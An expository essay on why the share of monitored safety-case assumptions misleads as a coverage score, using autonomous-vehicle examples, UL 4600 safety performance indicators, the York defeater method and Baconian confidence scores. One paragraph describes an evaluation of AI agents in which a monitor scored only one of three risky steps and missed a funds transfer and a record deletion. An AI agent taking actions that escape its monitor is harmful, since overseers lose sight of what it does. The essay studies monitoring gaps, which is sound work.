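# Why the percentage of monitored assumptions misleads as a coverage score

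## What the percentage measures and why people want it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) traces the practice to British rules of the 1980s for hazardous chemical sites. Developers of driverless vehicles took it up after 2020, when the standards body Underwriters Laboratories issued UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. The safety case for a driverless car contains many claims, and some of them may stop being true once the car is on the road. Engineers therefore attach field measurements to the claims, and eventually someone asks how much of the safety case those measurements cover. An obvious answer is the percentage of the lowest-level claims that have a measurement.

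### Claims, leaves and assumptions

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer and principal contributor to UL 4600, gives a small example in *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (2021). The claim that a vehicle avoids pedestrians is supported by three sub-claims: the vehicle detects pedestrians, it maneuvers around those it detects, and it stops if it cannot maneuver. Each sub-claim needs its own evidence, such as tests, analysis or simulation.

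In a real safety case, the engineers would keep dividing the claims. "Detects pedestrians" is too broad for any one test, so they would split it by lighting, sensor, type of pedestrian and so on, until each claim was narrow enough to check directly against evidence. The claims at the bottom are the leaves. The engineers have evidence for some leaves and simply accept others, for instance that nobody on foot will cross the road faster than a certain speed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reserves the word "assumption" for a claim asserted as true without justification. Claims with evidence and assumptions both count as leaves here, and either can turn out to be false.

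### Why the leaves need watching after deployment

Most of the evidence in a safety case dates from before the system went into service. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) gives two reasons why that is not enough for systems built on machine learning. First, developers have limited training and test data and an incomplete understanding of where the system will operate, so the argument may have been weaker from the start than it looked. Second, the world changes as the data drift away from what the model learned and new technology appears around the system.

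Koopman (2020), in *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)*, describes a car with two redundant computers. The safety calculation assumes that a computer fails once a year, but in service one of them fails every ten minutes, about 50,000 times the assumed rate. The car may still drive all day without trouble because the other computer keeps working. But if the two computers fail independently and take the same time to restart as before, the dangerous case in which both are down together also becomes about 50,000 times as frequent. In another of Koopman's examples, a "pedestrian" suddenly goes from a standstill to 20 miles per hour in front of the car. This might be a sprinter, but more likely rental scooters have been introduced in the town and an assumption about how fast pedestrians move no longer holds.

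Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, provides less hypothetical examples. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or pulled in its stop arm. The company updated the software and said it believed the fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, took up further school bus incidents that happened in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. By November, Wilson (2026) reported in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, NHTSA was investigating because violations had continued despite the update and the recall of 3,067 vehicles. Events on the road had contradicted first the claim that the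 car waits for the bus, and then the claim that the update had fixed the fault. A safety case could well rest on either claim, whatever the wording of Waymo's own.

The cars also had problems unrelated to school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control.

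### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600's tool for catching such failures is the safety performance indicator (SPI). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a metric compared with a threshold and attached to a particular claim in the safety case. The metric must come from measurement, not theory. The comparison gives true or false, and a false result is an SPI violation, which counts against the claim.

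A safety performance indicator (SPI) needs a metric, a threshold and a claim in the safety case that depends on them. A camera's 1% miss rate for objects is a metric but not an SPI, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the other sensors and on where the car drives. Smoothness in corners may have a metric and a threshold, but if no claim in the safety case depends on it, it is an ordinary performance indicator. Some thresholds make sense only for a whole fleet. Suppose the safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometers. One such incident in one car proves little, so the engineers have to check the fleet's history to see whether it was the one allowed or part of a trend.

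Wagner and Carlan distinguish an SPI from the evidence for a claim by purpose, though the two are easy to confuse because both may involve data and thresholds. Evidence supports the claim, and engineers generally collect it before an assessment. An SPI is meant to detect that the claim might be false.

SPIs come in two types. Lagging indicators record harm or failure that has already occurred, such as deaths, crashes and breakdowns in service. Leading indicators give early warning, through signs such as sensor malfunctions, perception errors and objects that the software classifies with low confidence. The types overlap. Wagner and Carlan class near misses and traffic violations as lagging, while Koopman points out that they also help to predict crashes. Lagging SPIs generally belong to claims high in the argument, and leading SPIs to claims lower down. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the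 Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) states that UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone, since the aim is to act before a loss.

### Counted coverage

Let *n* be the number of leaves in the argument and *m* the number of leaves with at least one SPI. Counted coverage is then

counted coverage = *m* / *n*

Here is the pedestrian argument with ten leaves. I invented the leaves, though several of the metrics follow Koopman's examples. I assume that each metric has a threshold.

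| Sub-claim | Leaf | Metric in the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Detects pedestrians | 1. The sensors together detect pedestrians by day | Missed pedestrians, by day |
| | 2. The sensors together detect pedestrians at night | Missed pedestrians, at night |
| | 3. The sensors fail independently (assumption) | Rate at which two sensors miss the same object |
| | 4. The training data represent local pedestrians (assumption) | Share of objects classified with low confidence |
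| Maneuvers around them | 5. Predictions of pedestrians' paths stay within an error limit | Rate of predictions outside the limit |
| | 6. The planned path leaves a buffer around each pedestrian | Buffer violations per 1,000 km |
| | 7. Pedestrians stay below an assumed top speed (assumption) | None |
| Stops if it cannot maneuver | 8. The brakes slow the car at the required rate | None |
| | 9. The road has the assumed grip (assumption) | None |
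| | 10. A second computer takes over if the first fails | None |

Six leaves out of ten have an SPI, so *m*/*n* = 6/10, or 60%.

A second SPI on leaf 1 would leave the figure at 60%, because that leaf already counts as monitored. An SPI on the top claim, such as collisions with pedestrians per million kilometers, would not count either, because the top claim is not a leaf. This is an advantage of the ratio, since a company cannot raise its score just by counting crashes.

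### The case for the ratio

The percentage is appealing partly because it takes almost no work to compute. Engineers often draw safety cases as trees in a standard notation, and a program can find the leaves (the nodes with nothing below them) and check each one for an SPI. Wagner and Carlan describe "live" safety cases, whose claims link to current evidence and to SPIs. A tool that held a safety case in this form could recompute the percentage after every edit. Nobody has to estimate a probability, and two people with the same file will get the same answer. If the leaves were weighted, the answer would depend partly on the weights someone chose.

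The percentage also shows a trend. Koopman makes this argument for a similar measure, the fraction of a safety standard that a team has met so far. Koopman warns that progress is probably not linear and that some clauses take more work than others, but says the fraction can still be very helpful for managing the engineering. The same goes for SPIs. If the toy argument goes from 60% in March to 80% in June with the same ten leaves, the team has put SPIs on two more leaves.

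The count is even more useful when broken down by branch. In the table, the detection branch has four SPIs for four leaves, the maneuvering branch has two for three, and the stopping branch has none for three. A team that has worked mostly on perception could easily overlook the gap in the stopping branch. The gap is serious because Koopman's failing computer would go unnoticed at leaf 10.

Managers and auditors want a single figure, and no official source provides one. UL 4600 calls for an independent assessor. According to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. But the standard has no pass/fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk, as the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* notes. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle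 Fleets* (2026) describes systematic methods for evaluating vehicle safety cases as still underdeveloped. A count is attractive in this situation because an auditor who is told that 60% of assumptions are monitored can quickly get a list of the other 40%.

Perhaps the best argument for the percentage is that, to raise it, engineers must decide for each new leaf what they would observe in the field if the claim were false, and how much of it would be too much. Making those decisions is worthwhile even if nobody ever reads the percentage.

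So the ratio is the right tool for some questions. A figure below 100% means that at least one leaf lacks a metric, and *n* − *m* is the number of such leaves. The ratio also shows whether monitoring has spread since the last review, provided nobody has redrawn the argument in between. These answers don't depend on how much each leaf matters, because a leaf with no SPI has no alarm of its own however the leaves are weighted. But they cover only the leaves that somebody wrote down. An assumption that nobody thought of appears in neither *m* nor *n*, and the scope statement of UL 4600, as ANSI publishes it, describes even the standard's own lists of topics as non-exhaustive.

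### Where the count goes wrong

Full coverage would leave no gaps, but large safety cases are unlikely to reach it. Ratiu and colleagues expect that engineers can feasibly put SPIs on only some claims. Real programs will therefore have partial coverage, where it matters a great deal which leaves have an SPI and how good each SPI is.

Counting monitored leaves causes three problems. First, every leaf counts equally, regardless of its criticality, which is the share of the system's risk that depends on it. Second, any leaf with an SPI counts as fully covered, regardless of the SPI's detection power, which is the probability that it raises an alarm in time to act once the claim has become false. Third, the percentage depends on granularity, which is how finely the engineers divided the argument, so the same monitoring on the same car can produce different percentages. Weighted coverage, which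 multiplies criticality by detection power for each leaf and adds up the results, is meant to fix the first two problems.

### Whether anyone publishes this ratio

No published standard or safety case appears to require or report exactly this percentage. Ratiu and colleagues' summary of the parts of UL 4600 that deal with SPIs, including an eight-clause chapter on defining them, collecting the data and acting on violations, contains no percentage. The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) does not cover activities after deployment.

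Ratiu and colleagues treat the claim that a set of SPIs sufficiently covers a safety case as one that needs its own argument. That argument must show that there are enough lagging SPIs to catch every system-level incident, enough leading SPIs to leave time for a response, and SPIs on all the important aspects of the safety case. They also propose using results to check coverage, with an alarm for when an SPI high in the safety case is violated but none of those below it has been. This would be direct evidence that the lower SPIs missed something, which a count of leaves can't provide.

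A similar ratio exists for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) computes the share of an agent's risky steps that a monitor scored. In one demonstration the monitor scored all three risky steps, for a ratio of 1.0. In another it scored one of three, for 0.333, and missed a transfer and the deletion of a record. When the researchers narrowed "risky" to the two tools that change something, the second ratio fell to zero, although the monitor had done the same work. The paper also states that a scored step does not show that the monitor was right. Its software blocks anything short of full coverage, so it uses the ratio to test for gaps rather than as a grade.

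This exact ratio does not appear in published work, so several of the cases below involve similar ones: the share of recorded doubts that engineers have removed, the share of a program that its tests run, and a percentage that the truck developer Aurora published for its safety case.

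## A self-driving car's object detector: one argument, several percentages

The University of York's guidance on autonomous systems stops at deployment. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, York researchers Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) present a method for deciding what to monitor after deployment and demonstrate it on part of a safety case for a self-driving car. They do not calculate a coverage percentage, but readers can calculate one from the claims and monitors in the example.

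### Seven claims about one component

The example concerns the object detection component, which uses a machine-learning model to identify objects around the car. The top claim is that this component meets a safety requirement, SR1. Two claims support it. The first is that tests demonstrate that the component meets SR1, and the second is that its design and development ensure that it can. The argument has seven more claims below these two.

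Under testing:

1. The component passes the relevant test cases.
2. The test cases are sufficient to show that it meets SR1 in the conditions where the car will operate.
3. The test platform is similar enough to the actual car.

Under design and development:

4. The machine-learning model meets its own safety requirements in its defined environment.
5. The design decisions are appropriate.
6. The development process keeps hazardous errors out of the component.
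7. The design contains no errors that could contribute to hazards.

Test results and reports support leaves 1 to 3, and a design review supports leaf 7. Leaves 4 to 6 are leaves only because Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's example omits the further argument and evidence beneath them.

### How the York method chooses monitors

According to Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, engineers often choose monitors by judgment alone or settle for whatever data they already have. The York method starts from the safety case instead. The engineers go through the argument element by element, including the evidence and the stated context, and ask what could foreseeably happen in service to defeat each one. Each answer is a defeater, a specific reason for doubting that element. Leaf 3, for example, concerns the similarity between the test platform and the car. If someone fits a different sensor to the car, the old test results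 may no longer apply. The defeater is that the vehicle has changed since deployment, and vehicle change reports would be the evidence for it.

Before deployment all the defeaters are hypothetical, and the engineers have to make sure they would notice if one came true. For each defeater they specify a monitor (what to observe), a criterion (how to judge the observations) and a trigger (the result that counts against the argument). For the top claim, the monitor is the number of pedestrians that the whole fleet fails to detect. The criterion is misses per 1,000 miles, and the trigger is a rate 10% above the rate in the tests. The component did comfortably better in the tests than SR1 requires, so the trigger prompts an investigation while the miss rate is still acceptable.

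The investigation may end in a rebuttal, perhaps that another way of detecting pedestrians makes up for the misses, or that they all come from one freak situation that is unlikely to recur. The engineers can then record the rebuttal in the argument. Otherwise they have to act, for example by limiting the car's speed, keeping it out of certain places or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy use the word "monitor" broadly. Their nine examples include bug reports, the time since the camera's last calibration and a check on which software version is running. Some of these are notifications rather than measurements, but they can serve as SPIs if the metric is the number of notifications and the threshold is zero. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues also allow SPIs that change only after certain events, such as a major software release.

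The paper gives a worked example but no field trial. Its authors planned case studies by independent engineers and wanted to observe how well the monitors performed in operation. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) still lists the analysis of a safety case among the ways to derive monitors for automated vehicles.

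### Counting the leaves

Three of the seven leaves have a monitor. For leaf 2, engineers compare the light levels, surfaces and colors in the car's camera images with those in the tests, and images outside the test distribution set off the trigger. For leaf 3 they collect vehicle change reports, and for leaf 7 bug reports. A single relevant report sets off the trigger for either of these two leaves.

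Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's diagram of the defeaters includes text only for the elements that have a defeater and shows the other four leaves as blank boxes. Counted coverage is therefore 3/7, or 43%. The diagram is a simplified extract, so the low score is not a criticism of the method.

That leaves six of the nine monitors. Two, which track missed pedestrians and the software version, belong to claims above the leaves. The other four come from related parts of the wider safety case and track incident reports, camera calibration, camera drift and lidar failures. All four could reveal problems with the object detector. If the camera drifted too fast, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy would have the engineers check claims about the camera in several branches of the argument. A team could reasonably link the drift monitor to leaf 4 as well, since the model may not meet its requirements on distorted images.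 The score would then rise to 4/7, or 57%, without any new monitoring.

### Splitting a leaf

Suppose the engineers replace leaf 3 with five narrower claims, namely that the test platform matches the car in its cameras, its lidar, its radar, its processors and the position of its sensors. The same change reports cover all five. The argument now has eleven leaves, and seven of them have a monitor:

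7/11 = 64%

Now suppose they leave leaf 3 alone and split leaf 4, which has no monitor. They write separate claims about how well the model detects pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles, animals and debris. There are again eleven leaves, but only three have a monitor:

3/11 = 27%

The car and its monitors are the same in both versions, so the engineers would learn of the same failures. If they split both leaves, the score is 7/15, or 47%. The percentage can therefore stay nearly the same from one review to the next even when the argument has changed.

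Splitting one monitored leaf into *k* parts changes the score from *m*/*n* to (*m* + *k* − 1)/(*n* + *k* − 1), which approaches 100% as *k* grows. Splitting an unmonitored leaf changes the score to *m*/(*n* + *k* − 1), which approaches zero. A team that needed 90% could reach it by splitting leaf 3 into 34 parts, for a score of 36/40.

The score can change like this without anyone trying to cheat. Leaf 4 has more argument beneath it in the full safety case, so an engineer who counted the full case would get a different figure from one who counted the extract. The score also creates a bad incentive. Engineers ought to examine a claim about a machine-learning model closely, but each new unmonitored leaf they write about it lowers their score.

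Researchers have found the same weakness in scores for confidence, meaning how strongly one should believe a safety argument. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve techniques for calculating confidence and found counterexamples to nine. In one of the main types of counterexample, the result depended on how the engineers had happened to divide up the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, discuss a simple version with two claims, one at 95% confidence and the other at 50%, which average 72.5%. If ten smaller claims replace the first, each also at 95%, the average becomes 90.9%.

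Bloomfield and Rushby, whose own method sometimes uses an average of this kind, consider the example contrived because this type of argument divides naturally into parts, so the number of parts is unlikely to be arbitrary. They add that confidence in each part should fall as the parts get smaller. If engineers divide a test campaign into ten, each tenth justifies less confidence than the whole campaign.

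I think the point about smaller parts is a fair defense of averaging confidence, but not of counting monitored leaves. A leaf either has a monitor or does not. All five parts of leaf 3 have one, so each counts in full and nothing offsets the larger number of leaves. The point about natural divisions is a slightly better defense. A company could write rules for how finely to divide its arguments and follow them, which would make its scores comparable from one year to the next, but not with those of a company that had different rules.

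### The monitor above the leaves

The rate of missed pedestrians is arguably the most useful monitor in the example, but it doesn't count toward the 43% because it belongs to the top claim. Counted coverage would stay at 43% if the company switched this monitor off, but would drop to 2/7, or 29%, if the company stopped collecting vehicle change reports.

A rise in missed pedestrians could come from a failure in any leaf. The test cases may have been too easy, the test platform may differ from the car, or the model may be worse than the engineers believed. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy therefore treat this trigger as a challenge to all the claims below the top one, and possibly to claims further up. The software version check has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it belongs to the claim about design and development, which sits above leaves 4 to 7.

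It is hard to count missed pedestrians without also counting crashes. One option is to count every claim instead of only the leaves. Five of the example's ten claims have a monitor, so the score would be 50%. Missed pedestrians would then count as much as bug reports, and splitting a leaf would still change the score. Another option is to count every leaf that has a monitor somewhere above it. All seven leaves would count, so the score would be 100%. Under that rule, a single crash counter at the top of a safety case would count as covering every leaf below it.

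Giving full credit to a monitor high in the argument would be wrong because it may be slow. Suppose the detector missed one pedestrian per 1,000 miles in the tests. If misses are independent of each other, the number in a given distance typically varies by about its square root. A fleet that expects 400 misses would typically see about 20 more or fewer by chance, so a 10% increase, or 40 extra misses, starts to stand out only after about 400,000 miles. A thousand cars that each drive 100 miles a day cover that distance in four days, while ten cars need 400 days. The same monitor with the same trigger might therefore raise its alarm far too late in the small fleet.

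Even a prompt alarm would not show which leaf had failed. Ratiu and colleagues propose watching for SPI violations whose cause nobody can find, because engineers cannot choose an adequate response without knowing the cause. Monitors on the leaves help engineers find it. If misses go up just after a batch of vehicle change reports, the engineers know where to look first. If misses go up while none of the three leaf monitors raises an alarm, either one of the four unmonitored leaves has failed or a leaf monitor has missed a failure.

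### Weighting the leaves

A better score would account for how much depends on each leaf and how well its monitor works. Counting the doubts engineers have removed, instead of the monitors, would not achieve this, because one test may give more support than another that covers more factors, as Graydon explains in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (2016).

Another approach is to put monitors where experts are least sure of the claims. Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025), in *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, tried this on a system that helps a car drive through construction zones. For each of five leaves, experts rated how far they accepted the claim and how much information they had to justify that decision. A formula turned the two ratings into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up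 to one. Three leaves had an uncertainty above the chosen limit of 0.2 and got four SPIs between them. The other two were exactly at the limit and got none.

Counted coverage is 3/5, or 60%, and there is at least a reason for the gaps. But in these formulas, uncertainty is one minus the experts' rating of their information. It does not depend on whether they accept or reject the claim, or on what would happen if the claim were false. Experts could be well informed about a leaf that carries most of the risk, and if they were, the method would not call for an SPI on it.

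Weighted coverage includes the risk directly. Let the weight *wᵢ* be the criticality of leaf *i*, as a share of the total risk, and let *sᵢ* be the detection power of its SPI, or zero if the leaf has none. The score is then

weighted coverage = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *wₙsₙ*

where the weights add up to one. Here is the calculation for the object detector, treating the example as if it were the whole system. All the weights and detection powers are fictitious.

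| Leaf | Monitor | *w* | *s* | *w* × *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tests passed | None | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Test cases sufficient | Camera images compared with tests | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 3. Test platform similar to car | Vehicle change reports | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| 4. Model meets its requirements | None | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Design decisions appropriate | None | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Development process sound | None | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
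| 7. No hazardous design errors | Bug reports | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.015 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.085 |

Weighted coverage is 8.5%, while counted coverage is 43%. Most of the difference comes from the weights. The three monitored leaves carry only 15% of the risk, so weighted coverage could not exceed 15% even if their monitors were perfect.

The detection powers account for the rest. They are guesses, but we have reasons to expect them to differ. Change reports should catch nearly every planned modification, but not a camera that somebody has knocked out of position without noticing. Bug reports help only if someone finds the bug. The image comparison would pick up unfamiliar light but could easily miss a new kind of scooter in familiar light.

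The formula gives counted coverage if every leaf has the same weight and every monitor is certain to work. With equal weights and the detection powers in the table, the score would be 1.7/7, or 24%.

The weighted score is also a better guide to where the next monitor should go. A monitor on either leaf 1 or leaf 4 would raise counted coverage from 43% to 57%. A perfect monitor on leaf 1 would add 5 percentage points to the weighted score, while one on leaf 4 that worked only half the time would add 30.

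The formula still leaves out the monitor for missed pedestrians. To include it, engineers could define *sᵢ* more broadly, as the probability that any monitor in the argument raises an alarm in time when leaf *i* fails. If the rate of missed pedestrians would expose a failing model half the time, leaf 4 would contribute 0.30 and the total would rise to 38.5%. That one monitor would contribute more than three times as much as the three leaf monitors together. The broader definition requires more guesswork, because engineers have to estimate how each higher monitor would respond to a failure in each leaf.

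Splitting a leaf does not change the weighted score, as long as the parts share the original weight and have the same detection power. If a leaf with weight *w* becomes *k* leaves whose weights add up to *w*, their total contribution is

*w*₁*s* + *w*₂*s* + … + *wₖs* = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *wₖ*)*s* = *ws*

Five parts of leaf 3 with a weight of 0.01 each contribute 5 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.045, the same as before the split. Five parts of leaf 4 still contribute zero. The score is 8.5% in both cases, whereas counted coverage changed to 64% when leaf 3 was split and 27% when leaf 4 was split.

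This works only if the engineers divide the weight. If they let each part of leaf 3 keep the full 0.05 and then rescaled all the weights to add up to one, the score would go from 8.5% to 22%. Detection power may also differ between the parts. For example, change reports might always catch a new processor but often miss a small shift in a sensor's position. If their average detection power over the parts, weighted by *w*, is not 0.9, the score will change, as it should, because the engineers have revised their estimate.

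### What the weighted formula assumes

Bloomfield and Rushby use a very similar formula for confidence. They multiply their confidence in each subclaim by its share of the risk and add up the results when the subclaims cover separate parts of a larger claim. In one of their examples, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from other cases, including the two together. Their confidence in these parts is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively, so the total is 90.5%. They also require a claim that the parts are "disjoint and complete" and multiply the total by their confidence in that claim. If that confidence is 99%, the result is 89.6%.

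Weighted coverage needs the parts to be disjoint too, which here means that only one leaf fails at a time. In practice, a single cause may make several leaves fail. If the car moves to a town with unusual crossings, the test cases may become insufficient and the model unreliable at the same time. The image comparison on leaf 2 might then alert the engineers to the problem with leaf 4, in which case 8.5% is too low. The figure can also be too high, for instance if a software update damages both the detector and the system that logs its errors.

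Redundant components cause a different problem because the same risk counts toward more than one of them. When a car has two computers and needs only one, most of the risk lies in both failing together. Each computer's share includes nearly all of that risk, so the two shares add up to more than one. Bloomfield and Rushby deal with overlapping hazards by giving the combination its own part. Engineers could do the same for leaves, although seven leaves already make 21 pairs.

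The formula also assumes that someone can estimate the weights. Graydon and Holloway observe that the techniques they reviewed lack strict guidelines for weights and similar inputs, and that such guidelines "might be impossible to furnish". Suppose another engineer gives the model a weight of 0.20 instead of 0.60, gives leaves 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 a weight of 0.15 each, and leaves the last 0.05 to leaf 1. The score for the same monitors would be 25.5%, three times as high. Both engineers would still agree that leaf 4 is the unmonitored leaf with the most risk, so the decision about which monitor to add next is more reliable than the percentage. The weights have a firmer basis when they come from a risk model, as in the case of an aircraft taxiing on its own.

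Detection power is no easier to estimate, especially for failures that have never happened. It also depends on the people who receive the alarm. Ratiu and colleagues suggest issuing a warning when new violations of an SPI arrive before anyone has finished analyzing the earlier ones. An alarm that waits in a queue for a month may not count as "in time to act", however quickly the car sent it.

Finally, the formula assumes that the argument contains every important assumption. The weights of the listed leaves add up to one, so a missing assumption has a weight of zero however dangerous it is. If 20% of the real risk came from things outside the argument and nothing monitored them, the true figure would be 0.8 × 8.5%, or 6.8%. Nobody can know the real share in advance. The York method reduces the problem by making engineers look for ways each element could fail, and Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also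 expect them to review the safety case periodically in case it needs more monitors. But the search starts from the elements already in the argument, so an assumption that nobody wrote down may still get no monitor.

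## A medical keypad: counting the doubts that have been removed

The York researchers use defeaters to decide what to monitor after deployment. A group at the Software Engineering Institute, a US defense-funded center at Carnegie Mellon University, had already used defeaters to work out how much confidence to place in an argument. The group's score has the same form as counted coverage, and much of the published criticism of that score also applies to counted coverage.

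Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), start from the principle that a claim deserves belief only to the extent that engineers have eliminated the reasons for doubting it, called defeaters. If they have identified *n* defeaters and eliminated *i* of them, their confidence in the claim is *i*|*n*, read as "*i* out of *n*". The group calls this a Baconian probability, after the philosopher Francis Bacon, and later named the method eliminative argumentation.

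### Six doubts about a keypad

The example is a fictitious medical device with a keypad for entering settings. Users might enter a wrong value if they press two keys at once, if one press registers twice, or if they misunderstand the markings. Goodenough and colleagues examine the claim that the markings are unambiguous.

The engineers begin with two general doubts. Experts reviewing the design might find ambiguous markings, and people using the keypad might make mistakes because of them. The engineers have evidence against both doubts, since a review found no ambiguities and the logs of user trials show no errors. But each piece of evidence raises more specific doubts.

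| Evidence | Specific doubt | Removed? |
|---|---|---|
| Design review found no ambiguities | The experts reviewed an out-of-date design | Yes |
| | The review process was deficient | Yes |
| Logs show no user errors | The logs are inaccurate | Yes |
| | There were too few trials to expose every ambiguity | Yes |
| | The users were atypical | No |
| | The conditions of use were atypical | No |

The six specific doubts replace the two general ones. Goodenough and colleagues count only the defeaters at or nearest the bottom of the argument, much as counted coverage includes only leaves. The engineers have removed four of the six, so their confidence in the claim is 4|6.

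Someone could always raise another doubt, such as whether the review's standards were any good. The group's rule is to stop when no further doubt seems credible, so *n* depends partly on when the engineers stop looking.

### Why 4|6 is not two thirds

A score of 4|6 does not mean 67% confidence. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein had already warned against this reading in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012), using the example of a claim for which two of four doubts had been removed. Shortening 2|4 to 1|2 would suggest that the engineers had thought of only two doubts and had one left to deal with, when they had thought of four and had two left. Writing 0.5 would leave out both the number of doubts identified and the number removed.

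The score also differs from the probability that the claim is true. The 2012 report describes a program made of four blocks of code and considers only errors so glaring that every run through the faulty code reveals them. If each block has a one in a thousand chance of containing such an error, the probability that the program has none is 0.999⁴, or 0.996, before any testing. After one test runs successfully through blocks 1, 2 and 4, the probability rises only to 0.999, while the Baconian score rises from 0|4 to 3|4. A claim that scores 0|4 can therefore be likely to be true even though nobody has checked it. Similarly, a system with no monitors could be safe.

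In the keypad paper, Goodenough and colleagues call the denominator "not so interesting". They care mainly about the residual doubt, the number of defeaters not yet eliminated, because those are the remaining reasons to disbelieve the claim.

In a 2016 proposal that Graydon describes, Duan and colleagues interpret the same pair of numbers differently. They place more confidence in 8 out of 10 than in 4 out of 5, though the fractions are equal, because the engineers have found and dealt with more doubts. Someone judging by the doubts that remain would prefer 4 out of 5, which leaves one instead of two.

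### One test, two scores

The four-block program has only two routes through it. The test took one, and the other goes through block 3. If the engineers argue that no block contains a glaring error, they have four doubts and the test removes three, for a score of 3|4. If they argue that no route contains one, they have two doubts and the test removes one, for a score of 1|2. The program, the test and the overall claim are the same in both cases.

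Goodenough and colleagues conclude that nobody should compare Baconian probabilities from different arguments, and that the argument with 3|4 is no better or stricter than the one with 1|2. The object detector had the same granularity problem, but here the inventors of the score point it out themselves.

They add that one doubt remains either way, which makes residual doubt look like a more stable measure than the score. But the two arguments agree only because the program is small. Suppose we join three copies end to end, so that the code branches and rejoins three times, giving ten blocks and eight routes. One test covers seven blocks and one route, so it scores 7|10 and leaves three doubts if we count blocks, or scores 1|8 and leaves seven if we count routes. A second test that took the opposite branch each time would remove all three doubts about blocks but only one of the seven about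 routes. The number of remaining doubts, like the score, therefore depends on how the engineers divide the argument.

### Important and trivial doubts

The 2012 report concedes that some defeaters are more likely than others, and that the score "really should account for relative defeater likelihood or importance". The group promised to return to the subject. In a 2013 workshop paper, which Graydon quotes, they considered a claim with two defeaters, one more important than the other. Removing the more important one ought to justify more confidence than removing the other, but the score is 1|2 either way.

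The group nevertheless decided that the score did not need importance ratings. They argued that developers do not fill a safety case with extremely unlikely, nearly harmless hazards just to take credit for dealing with them, so they would not list trivial defeaters for that purpose either.

In Graydon's counterexample, a claim rests on software test results. One defeater is that the engineers tested the wrong version of the software. Another is that random memory errors corrupted the test report while someone was typing it. The two count equally, although the second is extremely unlikely. The group could fairly answer that no sensible engineer would list it.

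The keypad is a harder test of their reply, because they thought all six of its doubts worth listing. In their version, both open doubts concern the user trials, and the engineers have removed every listed doubt about the design review. If the engineers had instead shown that the users and conditions were typical, but not that the logs were accurate or that the experts had reviewed the current design, the score would still be 4|6. But the logs might be wrong and the review might describe an old keypad, so the engineers could no longer rely on either piece of evidence. All 15 ways to remove four of the six doubts give the same score.

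The reply also relies on the kind of judgment it was supposed to make unnecessary, because someone has to decide which doubts are trivial enough to leave out. This gives those doubts a weight of zero and all the others a weight of one. Engineers who can make that distinction can probably also tell a serious doubt from a moderate one.

The reply also doesn't help when engineers overlook a doubt that matters. If nobody had thought about user errors, the argument would have rested on the review alone, with a score of 2|2 and no residual doubt, whereas the engineers who ran user trials and thought critically about them get 4|6.

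### What *i*|*n* originally meant

The notation comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who used it to grade the support for scientific hypotheses. One of Cohen's examples, which Graydon retells, is Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colors apart. Von Frisch tested whether bees would return to a source of sugar on a piece of blue cardboard. They might have found it by its smell or shape, so he varied those too.

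In Cohen's method, each field of research has a list of variables that could prove a hypothesis wrong, starting with the most dangerous. Test 1 varies the first variable, test 2 varies the first two together, and so on. A hypothesis that passes test 4 must therefore also have passed tests 1 to 3. The *i* in *i*|*n* is the number of the last test that the hypothesis passed.

Under these rules a score of 4|6 can arise in only one way, compared with 15 for the keypad. A higher score always means more support, provided the hypotheses face the same tests. But Cohen's scores are ordinal, like places in a race, and do not show how far apart two hypotheses are. The step from 1|4 to 2|4 may be much larger than the step from 3|4 to 4|4, so adding or averaging the scores makes no sense. Cohen also held that scores from different fields are not comparable, because the variables differ in number and importance.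 The exceptions are zero and full marks, which mean the same in every field.

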